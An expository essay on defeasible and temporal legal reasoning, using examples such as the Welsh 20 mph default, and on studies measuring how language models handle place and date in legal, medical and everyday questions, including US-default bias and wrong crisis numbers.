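A law stays in force without anyone renewing it, and changing it usually leaves a record. Welsh law does not extend into England in a similar way. If we applied the event calculus to distance east of Cardiff instead of time since 1984, the program would apply the 20 mph default across England until it found a record of something ending it. To prevent this, we would have to list the border as an event that ends the 20 mph default but not the 200-yard test.

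Neighbouring countries often have similar rules. Much of mainland Europe has a default speed limit of 50 km/h in towns, so guessing a country's limit from its neighbour's would often work there. But each country chooses its own limit, so a change in one gives no reason to expect the same change in the other. When Spain lowered the limit to 30 km/h in 2021 on urban streets with one lane in each direction, the French default stayed at 50.

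Place does behave like time along a single road. A driver who passes a 40 mph sign assumes that the limit continues until another sign ends it, which is the event calculus rule with distance in place of time. Not everything persists over time. A temporary limit for roadworks may end on a date fixed in advance, so the event calculus needs an event for its expiry. If a question about a country's default figure omits the date, the last known figure is therefore a reasonable guess, and a much better one than a neighbouring country's figure would be if the question omitted the country.

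### Proofs and actual reasoners

A person or a language model that answers "20 mph" for Cardiff may have applied a default and an exception, or may have memorised the answer, and we can't tell which from these proofs. The complexity results cover the worst cases for a procedure that must always be right, so they don't show that such a reasoner will fail. A reasoner that makes occasional mistakes, or meets only easy cases, can avoid the worst-case amount of computation.

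The logics determine how the correct answer changes with the premises. If we move the date of the Cardiff question back to June 2023, the number should change to 30 but the unit should still be miles per hour. If we then move the place to Bristol, the answer should stay the same.

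## Controlled tests: models told the place, the date or the exception

If a model gives the same speed limit for a lit street in Cardiff in June 2023 and in March 2024, we can't blame a missing index, since the question names the place and the date. Either the model hasn't learned the law or it reasons badly with what it has learned. (Questions that leave the place out, such as those in a test set called LocQA, belong to the next section.)

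Researchers can narrow down the cause of a model's errors by varying how much of the law they include in the prompt. When a prompt names only the place, the model has to remember the law there. If the prompt also gives every rule and exception, the model hardly needs its memory, so most errors come from its reasoning.

### Naming the place

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SITUATEDQA*, asked crowdworkers which questions in existing test sets have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them. In one widely used set of search questions, about 16.5 per cent did. The share is probably higher among the questions people really ask, because annotators often reject a question when they can't agree which place it is about. To get enough examples, Zhang and Choi deleted the place names from questions that had them. One resulting question was "When was the last time states were created?", whose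 answer is 1959 in the United States and 1 October 1996 in Nigeria. To tell a system which country they meant, they added a phrase such as "in Nigeria" to the end of the question.

The systems of the time were about 10 percentage points less accurate for rarely mentioned places than for common ones. They were also about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the systems were trained than on others, even when they could search an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. Those systems were tiny by today's standards, but similar gaps appear in later models.

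In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems that people had posted on a legal advice forum and removed anything that pointed to a particular country. In each prompt, they combined one problem with one city and asked for an answer, a reference to the law behind it and a summary of that law. Two lawyers looked up the laws and graded the 900 summaries.

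In one problem, a landlord still has a tenant's deposit 45 days after the lease ended. For Los Angeles, a model correctly answered that the landlord must return the deposit within 21 days, but it cited subsection (g)(1) of section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code instead of (h)(1). This counted as a minor error. In another problem, a defendant flees before a final court date. For Sydney, the model cited a section that it described as letting a court issue an arrest warrant. The section is about offenders who challenge the revocation of their parole, so this counted as a major error.

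The lawyers found errors in 45 per cent of responses for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. For major errors alone, the rates were 24, 37 and 46 per cent. These figures count "no written law applies" as free of error, and Gemini gave that response about a quarter of the time. Without those responses, the overall rates rise to 50, 61 and 68 per cent.

Curran and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less text about the law of smaller jurisdictions. Their results for Sydney fit this. Errors appeared in 39 per cent of the responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole of Australia, and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales. California's law may also be easier to learn because much of it is in a few large codes. But that can't explain why the models did better for London than for Sydney, since their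 London responses cited even more separate laws.

The grades cover the reference and the summary, but not the answer itself. The response to the tenant in Los Angeles gave a correct answer but counted as an error, so the error rates probably overstate how often a user would be misled. Curran and colleagues also asked each model each question ten times and graded the most common response. The more often a model repeated its response word for word, the less likely that response was to contain an error. This somewhat supports honesty tests that repeat questions to find out what a model has learned.

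Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CROSSLEX*, used much newer models and multiple-choice questions about the law of China, California and Germany. In one of their cases, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on ratification by the buyer's guardian. In California, the buyer may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the consent of a legal representative, before or after the purchase. Yang and colleagues turned each case into three kinds of question:

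- *One place*: which conclusion is right in, say, Germany?
- *Combined*: which option gives the right conclusions for China, California and Germany together?
- *Matching*: which conclusion from a list belongs to each place?

The table gives the percentage of questions that five of the 17 models answered correctly.

| Model | One place | Combined | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
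| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

The near-perfect scores for one place partly reflect how Yang and colleagues chose their questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer with suitable citations, and then had legal reviewers check it. This removed many of the questions that would be hard for recent models.

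Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching scores that models can recognise the right legal conclusions but still assign them to the wrong countries. This seems right for some models. Llama 3.3 matched California correctly 78 per cent of the time but China only 42 per cent, as we would expect if it knew some of the law and mixed up the rest.

GPT-5.6's errors look different. It matched each place correctly about half the time, hardly more often than it matched all three. If these figures cover the same questions, it got every match wrong in at least four questions out of ten. If it had only swapped California and Germany, it would still have matched China. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had agreed on the answers to these questions, so their successors probably know the law. A problem with the answer format seems more likely than ignorance of the law to explain much of GPT-5.6's low score, and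 much of Gemini 3.1's, which follows the same pattern.

Citations remained a weakness. On questions about one place, GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 for citing the right authorities and Gemini 3.1 scored 46, although nearly all their answers were correct. The late-2024 models had the same weakness when they gave the Los Angeles tenant the right rule but cited the wrong subsection. Smaller models were also much more accurate on some places than others. Qwen3-8B answered 95 per cent of the one-place questions correctly for China and 90 per cent for California, but only 57 per cent for Germany.

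### Giving the date of the events

To answer a legal question about a past event, a model needs the law of that time, even if it has since learned a newer version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this with 312 questions about German statutes. (This is Max Prior, not the logician Arthur Prior.) A model wrote the questions from dated versions of the statutes, and legal experts rejected more than half of its attempts.

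In one question, on 3 March 2017 a police officer stops a motorist who smells strongly of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. Was the order lawful? It was not, because at that time a judge had to order the sample unless the delay would have endangered the investigation. Since 24 August 2017 police have been able to order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases, so the order would be lawful under current law. The question gives the date but doesn't mention that the law has changed.

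Prior and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, all from late 2025, on 197 questions about older law. The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion on the 113 questions that involve a single provision. For the last column, software took the date from the question, discarded all versions of the statute not in force then, and gave the model the provisions that seemed relevant. The ranges cover two ways of choosing those provisions.

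| Model | From memory | With web search | With law filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have only two possible conclusions, so a model could get about half of those right by guessing. The prompt also lowered the scores from memory, for a reason that has little to do with dates. It told models to rely only on the legal texts supplied and to decline if these were insufficient, but in this setting none were supplied. Claude declined 25 of the 113 questions, which was a reasonable way to follow the instructions.

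Web search was much less reliable than the filtered collection. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The other settings showed no significant difference between the two periods. The preference for recent law therefore seems to come mainly from the search results.

Filtering helped just as much with law that was too new for a model to have learned. In one of the 115 questions of this kind, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025, a month after the law began to allow objections by email. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40 per cent of these questions from memory and on 83 per cent when given the filtered law. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved from 24 per cent to between 83 and 87 per cent.

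With the date filter on, the software chooses the version of the law and the model only has to read it. Accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the filter for a subset of the questions, though they give no figure. The gains therefore show that models can apply old law once they have it, but don't establish whether they can work out which version they need.

### Giving the date on which a document stops applying

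*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether models can decide for themselves that a document is out of date. It used 50 cases in which official sources show when an old rule or recommendation stopped applying. Each model received the same old document and question twice, once with a date when the document was still valid and once with a date when it no longer was. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one.

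Ahmed and colleagues discuss, among other changes, the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades. A test item based on this change would give the model a document explaining the *Chevron* doctrine and ask whether courts should defer to agencies. The correct answer is yes if the model is told the year is 2020 and no if it is told the year is 2025.

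In two further versions of each item, the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The table below shows how much more often each model chose the old answer when it was still right than when it was out of date. A perfect score is 100 points, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
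|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, the larger Qwen model made the required switch in 6 of the 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 7. Once the prompt stated when the document stopped being valid, Qwen switched in all 50 cases with either the sentence or the table, while Llama switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

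The end date would help a theorem prover in the same way. In the event calculus, a prover whose list of events includes the start of the *Chevron* doctrine but not its end will still apply the doctrine in 2025. A model that keeps the old answer when it has only the dates may therefore be reasoning correctly from incomplete information. In some cases, its training data could not have included the change. Llama 3.1's training text, for example, ends in December 2023, before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*.

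Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used medical questions that a model had answered correctly with no document. When they added an outdated document, labelled only with its year, the smaller Qwen model got 37 per cent of these questions wrong and the smaller Llama model 30 per cent. Instructing the models to follow the document over prior knowledge raised the figures to 75 and 66 per cent, though giving the old answer then complies with the instruction.

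All four models in the test of dates are from 2024. Ahmed and colleagues also ran the document experiment on a newer model, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, which changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document. This result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would respond better to dates than the 2024 models did.

Asking models to check whether a document is current did not solve the problem. The models sometimes labelled a document as superseded or uncertain and still followed it in their answers. The labels were unreliable too. Llama labelled every outdated medical document as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones.

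### Stating the rule and its exceptions

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models all the rules they needed. They tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of reasoning with sentences such as "birds fly", which allow exceptions without mentioning them. One pattern has the same structure as the UK and Welsh speed limits: birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety doesn't fly. To check that the models' answers didn't rely on prior information about birds, Kirkpatrick and Sterken also wrote versions about invented creatures called zarpies.

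Another item gives models the rule that adults have driving licences and the fact that Mary has none. The models must then judge whether it is reasonable to infer, defeasibly, that Mary is not an adult. The expected answer is yes. GPT-4 answered yes, and Mixtral 8x7B answered no.

Whether Mixtral was wrong depends on the logic. Rational closure treats the rule about adults as an ordinary "if … then" unless the facts contradict it, so it concludes that Mary isn't an adult. In Reiter's and Nute's logics, a default works in only one direction, here from being an adult to having a licence, so nothing follows about Mary's age. Rational closure fails on another pattern, in which dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. The expected conclusion is that Fido is hairy, but rational closure discards both rules about dogs because Fido breaks one of them. Lexicographic closure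 gives the expected answer in both cases. Both patterns are among the 15 that Kirkpatrick and Sterken treat as uncontroversial, so a model that had learned Reiter's logic perfectly would still lose marks.

On those 15 patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96 per cent. Seven models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and three models specialised in code scored far below it. Some of the high scores may reflect a tendency to answer yes. "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" do not *deductively* imply that Tweety flies, since Tweety may be an exception. Averaged over all the models, 81 per cent of answers correctly accepted such inferences as defeasible, but only 25 per cent correctly denied that they were deductive.

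*Chain-of-thought* prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, usually improves performance on logic problems. Here it lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among the models that had scored above 75 per cent without it. A 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 94 to 81 per cent. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken read a sample of the failures, they found that some models treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or insisted that a conclusion must follow with certainty. Two versions of GPT-4o improved, by 5 and 17 points.

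The harm seems not to extend to newer models that developers have trained to reason at length. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, ran the same model, Qwen3-32B, with and without its "thinking" mode, and it did far better with it. Their test consists of conversations in which facts arrive one at a time. The objects have invented names, but with ordinary words a short conversation would be:

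1. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, and block A is heavy. Is block A on the table? (Yes.)
2. Block A is red. Is it on the table? (Still yes.)
3. Block A is an exception to the rule. Is it on the table? (Now the expected answer is no.)

The model can answer yes, no or unknown. In conversations like this one, it must also say whether the new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

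Most models handled facts that supported their previous answer much better than facts that undermined it. When GPT-5.1 had been answering yes, it gave the expected answer after 97 per cent of strengthening facts but only 3.5 per cent of weakening ones. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 67 percentage points without thinking and 1 point with it. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after people's tendency to resist evidence against their beliefs. GPT-5-mini recognised 95 per cent of the weakening facts as weakening, but gave the expected answer after only 20 per cent of them. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that it understood the new fact but failed to revise its answer.

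I doubt that this explanation fits GPT-5-mini. In the parts of conversations where the correct answer changed, it kept its first answer only 2 per cent of the time, so it rarely repeated "yes". Many of its wrong answers were probably "unknown", and if so, Nute's logic would often support them. Learning that block A is an exception to a rule removes a reason for thinking it is on the table, but does not by itself show that it is somewhere else. GPT-5.1 is a clearer case of failing to change an answer, since it kept its first answer 43 per cent of the time.

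Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether models ignore exceptions that apply to something else. In these conversations, subclasses inherit the properties of their class, as Wales inherits the UK's rules. Some of the new facts concern a different branch of the hierarchy and shouldn't change the answer, just as a lower speed limit in Spain doesn't change the limit in France. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 per cent of such facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

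### Models compared with provers

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a program that computes the right answers from the rules. Most of its 1,440 problems are written in symbols. Each problem contains premises, strict and defeasible rules and, where they matter, priorities between them. In one of the twelve tasks, the model has to label each statement on a list as justified, overruled or undecided.

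The Cardiff rules would be a very small problem of this kind. Because the Welsh rule has priority, "not 30" is justified and "30" is overruled. If we delete the priority, both become undecided.

The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82 per cent of the problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45 per cent, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 29 per cent. Deveci and colleagues did not test any Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary ones. More reasoning usually helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B, for example, solved 14 per cent without thinking and 27 per cent with it.

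Most models got much of a problem right without solving all of it. On the labelling task, Qwen3.5 27B earned 89 per cent of the available partial credit but labelled every statement correctly in only 36 per cent of problems. It fully solved 73 per cent of problems on the simplest third of the levels and 10 per cent on the most complex third. Existing provers for defeasible logic do not have this difficulty at this scale, since they can handle hundreds of thousands of rules. A model that labels most statements correctly may be good enough for a user who asks about one street, but one wrong label can spoil the result of a program that relies on the whole list.

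Stating a priority also helps only if the model applies it correctly. Some problems require comparing two chains of reasoning by the last rule in each. Others require comparing them by the weakest element in each. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 93 per cent of the problems that used the last rule and 72 per cent of those that used the weakest element. The two sets contain different problems, so the method of comparison may not account for the whole difference.

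Training can close some of the gap. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on newly generated problems, using the program's verdicts as the reward. Its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20 to 53 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks that require changing a set of rules to produce a required result, where success rose from 24 to 80 per cent. On tasks that require analysing a set of rules, it rose only from 16 to 27 per cent. The training made no difference on an older test of whether models withdraw a conclusion when new evidence calls for it, which the model almost never did before or after training.

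Sadhu and colleagues found that models' answers, unlike a prover's, depend on the order of the questions. Gemma 4 31B recognised 97 per cent of the weakening facts as weakening when it was first asked whether the conclusion still held, but only 26 per cent when the questions came in the opposite order.

If a prover has no rule about rental deposits in Sydney, it derives nothing about them, and its user can see that something is missing. But the late-2024 models that Curran and colleagues tested usually produced a specific section number and a fluent summary, whether or not they had learned the law. Naming the city in the prompt did not prevent this, because it identified the relevant law without supplying its content.

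A developer can have ordinary software compare the dates, as Prior and colleagues did, and use the model only to read the provision that was in force. This works only if someone has recorded when each version applied. Publication dates are a poor substitute. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents partly by how recent they were, errors caused by outdated documents fell by 5 to 10 points if the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Even with accurate dates, preferring the newest document would give the wrong law for the blood sample of March 2017.

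## Audits: which place models assume when none is named

When a question names no place, a model must pick one, list several or stay general. Audits record which of these it does, and which place it picks. The term *assumed place* describes only the answer, not what happens inside the model. Some answers don't reveal an assumed place. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number could be answering for the United States, Canada or Mexico.

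### Public rules in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", on taxes, work, health care and other public matters. They removed country names and other local references, and made an English and a Chinese version of each prompt. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese, answered every prompt under three conditions: with no further instruction, when told to be helpful and concise, and when told to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 replies without seeing which model had written them. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83 per cent.

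The table pools the seven models and gives the percentage of replies that used each country's rules.

| Prompt | US | China | One other place | Several places | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| English, only one answer | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Chinese, only one answer | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

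When instructed to give one answer, the models used US rules in 74.5 per cent of their English replies and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of their Chinese replies. English appears to be the stronger cue only under this instruction. Without it, about half of the Chinese replies committed to a single country, compared with about a quarter of the English ones. The instruction tripled the share of US answers in English but hardly changed the share of Chinese answers in Chinese.

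All seven models leaned towards China in Chinese and towards the United States in English, so the developer's nationality can't be the main explanation. Wang and Suresh suggest that English text about taxes or unions mostly concerns American institutions, and that human feedback during training may reinforce this. They add that their audit can't separate these causes from differences in wording between the two versions, or from companies' hidden instructions to their models.

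The wording of the prompts may affect these results. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The prompt about administrative appeals also contains *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure in mainland law. A careful human reader would guess mainland China too. English is much weaker evidence of a country, which is consistent with the larger share of comparisons and general answers to the English prompts.

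All 60 prompts are noun phrases that read like encyclopedia titles, so they invite an overview. Someone who asks "how long can I claim unemployment benefit?" wants a number, and models may assume one country more often when answering such questions.

### LocQA's measure of US bias

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, covered more languages with a test set called LocQA. It has 44 questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", in 12 languages. Annotators supplied the correct answer to each question for 49 *locales*, for a total of 2,156 question-answer pairs. A locale is a language as used in one country, such as French in Canada. Each of 32 models, the newest from late 2025, answered every question once in each language, with no instructions and no location.

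Counting how often a model gives the American answer would overstate its bias, because other countries share some of those answers. A model that says in Indonesian that the legal drinking age is 21 is right about Indonesia. LocQA therefore subtracts the overlap that the correct answers already contain:

US bias = observed − expected

The observed part is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the US answer. The expected part is the share of the language's locales for which the US answer is correct, averaged over the questions.

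Suppose the test had only three questions in French, and only France and Canada as locales:

- The shape of a stop sign is an octagon in the United States, France and Canada, so the share is 1.
- The emergency number is 911 in the United States and Canada but 112 in France, so the share is 1/2.
- The US constitution was signed in 1787, which is wrong for both France and Canada, so the share is 0.

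The expected value is (1 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. If a model answers "an octagon", "112" and "1787", two of its three replies contain the US answer, so the observed value is 0.67 and the bias is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17.

Suppose the model answers the second question with "112 in France and 911 in Canada". That reply is more useful and doesn't mention the United States, but it contains 911, so the observed value rises to 1 and the bias to 0.5. The measure corrects for shared answers as if each reply gave only one answer, so a model that lists several will usually get a higher bias score.

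Across the 11 languages other than English, the expected value was 26 per cent and the average observed value was 50 per cent, for a bias of 0.24. Models ranged from about 0 (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4). Some of that range reflects how readily a model gives a definite answer. In 18 per cent of replies, the grading software found neither a correct local answer nor the US one, and models with many such replies had lower bias scores. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar ranking of models when they left those replies out.

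The bias also depended on the topic. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and country, such as the currency or the telephone code, and only 0.05 for questions about law. But LocQA has only three law questions, and two of them (whether jaywalking can bring a fine and whether pepper spray is illegal) have yes-or-no answers that many countries share. LocQA therefore gives little evidence about the kind of legal question that Wang and Suresh asked.

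### What the American answers look like

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the replies that contained a US answer into five types:

- *Intrusion* (17.5 per cent of all replies): the model gives the local answer and adds the US one. Asked in Korean for "my" telephone code, a model listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan.
- *Selection* (8.7 per cent): the US answer is right for some speakers of the language, and the model prefers it. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model answered "911", which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number.
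- *Erasure* (6.5 per cent): the US answer replaces the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the American one.
- *Framing* (1.4 per cent): the model explains the local answer by comparing it with the United States.
- *Valid overlap* (most of the rest): the local and US answers happen to be the same.

The most common type does little harm, because a Korean reader can pick the right code from the labelled list. Erasure is much more harmful but about a third as common. The bias of 0.24 measures how prominent the United States is in the replies, and it overstates how often they would mislead someone.

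The same distinction matters for instruction tuning. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after tuning and found that US bias increased in every model family, which they call a "Cultural Alignment Tax". The tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Longer lists raise the bias score by themselves, so much of the increase may come from replies like the Korean one.

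Instruction tuning tended to reduce a second bias, which favours some countries over others that share their language. LocQA scores this bias by comparing how often a model's replies match a country's answers with how often they would if every country counted equally. A score of 1 is neutral. In Spanish, models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Countries with more speakers scored higher, by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase, and population explained 41 per cent of the variation. But models neglected the Democratic Republic of the Congo, even though it has more French speakers than any country except France.

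Whether models should treat countries equally is debatable. If a model can give only one answer in Spanish, Mexico's will be right for many more people than El Salvador's, so a developer might reasonably want the model to default to it.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the test with the place stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" US answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models. Their number can still fall as their share rises. If one model makes 30 mistakes, of which 6 are US answers, and a better one makes 10, of which 4 are, the share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent while the number drops from 6 to 4. At least some US answers have a cause other than a missing place, because these prompts named the place.

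### Variation within one country

Naming a country doesn't always make a question specific enough to have one answer. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India about everyday customs and built a test set called Indica from the answers. Asked when shops most commonly offer discounts, participants from the north, west and centre said Diwali, those from the south said Diwali and the harvest festival of Pongal, and those from the east said Durga Puja. The study counted a region as having an answer only if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of those 132 (39.4 per cent).

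That figure probably understates how much the regions share. Matching was strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. Five people are also a small sample for a region of tens or hundreds of millions. Customs vary more gradually than laws, and agreement was highest on traffic and transport, where national rules apply.

To find which region models assume, Madhusudan and colleagues turned 79 of the questions into multiple-choice items with options from different regions, and did not name the regions. Eight models answered each item 30 times, with the options in random order. All eight favored the answers of central India (chosen 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected by chance) and northern India (1.14 to 1.32 times). Most chose those of the west and east less often than expected by chance. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest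 two explanations, the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text and the dominance of Hindi-language film, but tested neither.

Even when the question named a region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", the models' answers to open questions were fully correct only 13 to 21 per cent of the time. Most of the other answers were partly correct, usually because the model gave the regional custom but added details that didn't belong to it. So a model that answers for the north when no region is named may be unable to answer accurately for the east.

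### Unmarked US defaults in replies to real questions

The audits so far used questions that researchers wrote for the purpose. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected 3,077 English questions that people had actually put to chatbots on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law. One of their criteria for grading the replies is the absence of US bias, which a grader checks in three steps:

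1. Does the question point to a country? Naming a US state or the tax form W-2 points to the United States, and "NHS" points to Britain.
2. If it points to none, does the reply rely on US agencies, laws, dollar amounts or professional standards?
3. If so, does it clearly say that they are American, or tell the user to check local rules? A reply fails if it does neither.

In one example, a user asks whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers. The reply says yes and lists the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Agriculture and other American employers without mentioning that they are American. Adding "In the United States" at the start would satisfy the criterion, so the criterion penalises the failure to name the country and leaves models free to choose which country to assume. It is also one-sided, because a reply that applied British law to the same question without saying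 so would pass.

The table gives the percentage of replies that failed, first for questions with a short factual answer and then for those that call for analysis or advice.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 8.0 / 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 / 13.4 | 9.1 / 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 / 9.5 | 21.0 / 20.6 |

These rates are much lower than those of Wang and Suresh, partly because many of the questions, such as "Foods high in protein", hardly depend on place. The failure rate must be higher among those that do. Web search helped only Gemini, and Claude's failure rate roughly doubled with it. For a question in English that names no country, a search may well return American pages.

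The numbers are rough. Ceron and colleagues graded replies with a model, GPT-5.4 mini, and checked its grades against human labels on only 31 examples of US bias. The two human annotators agreed less on this criterion than on any other. Their agreement was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is often unclear whether a reply is tied to the United States or just uses an American example.

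### An unspoken inference from language to place

In the notation of defeasible logic, the pattern in these audits resembles a pair of rules:

- *r*₁: the question is in Chinese ⇒ it is about China
- *r*₂: the user names another country ⇒ it is not about China
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

Wang and Suresh tested only the first rule, since none of their prompts named a country. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested both rules using the case of a 38-year-old who has had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and nausea. Wong described the symptoms to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages and recorded how often it recommended an emergency room.

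| Language | No place named | United States named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. When Wong added to the English prompt that the patient was in Mumbai, the rate fell from 30 per cent to 0, and for Tokyo it fell to 7 per cent. A stated place can therefore override whatever the language suggested, as *r*₂ requires. The explanations accompanying the recommendations never mentioned a place, so a patient reading one would have no reason to suspect that the advice depended on place.

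Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's medical habits. The second column suggests that this explanation is incomplete. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, naming the United States should have made the six rates equal, but they ranged from 40 to 97 per cent. Wong tested only one case on one model, so it is hard to say what else was involved. Wong also did not compare the advice with that of doctors in each country, so we don't know which rate was best.

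A model may also assume different places for different parts of an answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) asked models to guess a user's country and, separately, to answer questions about pictures, such as how far away something was. Without any clues, the models mostly declined to guess the country or said the United States. Yet they answered mainly in metric units, which are a sensible guess for the world as a whole but not for an American user.

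Clues in the conversation did not fully solve this. After one clue, such as the name of a French shop, the best models identified the country about 80 per cent of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering removed most of the gap in the larger models. An inference that a model can draw when asked may therefore have no effect on its answer when nobody asks. (Experiments that change a model's internal activity, which the next section describes, test this link more directly.)

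### Emergency numbers

A wrong default is most dangerous when someone needs urgent help. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent 29 chatbots messages from a fictional person at risk of suicide. According to Scienceline, 23 of them suggested emergency care, and 18 of those initially gave numbers for another country. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most bots gave American numbers, and only just over half gave the right one even after the researchers told them the location. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) also found that models tested outside the United States commonly offered American crisis contacts.

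Developers can build the same assumption into a safety check. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a filter for mental-health chatbots that blocks any reply to a person in crisis unless the reply contains 988 or 911. This is a reasonable precaution for users in the United States, but in Britain the filter would block a reply that gave only 999 and the number of a British helpline.

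An app can avoid the problem if it knows where the user is. When a reporter for The Verge in London told ChatGPT and Gemini of thoughts of self-harm, both gave correct British crisis lines without asking for a location. When the reporter used a VPN, which makes a device appear to be in another country, both chatbots gave that country's lines instead. LocQA's prompts contained only the question, so its results don't predict how such an app behaves. Giving the right crisis lines also doesn't show that an app would correctly answer a question about somewhere else, such as one from Cardiff about the speed limit in Bristol.

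### Whether to assume a place or ask

The argument for a default is that it gives most people what they want immediately. Suppose 90 per cent of the people who ask about unemployment insurance in simplified Chinese mean mainland China. If the model assumes mainland China, 10 per cent get the wrong rules. If it asks where they are, everyone gets the right rules (assuming the model knows them) but has to send another message. Asking is better on average only if a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad as an extra message. A wrong deadline for claiming benefits could easily be that bad, but a wrong date for a public holiday probably isn't. In English the default fits fewer people, so a smaller harm would justify asking.

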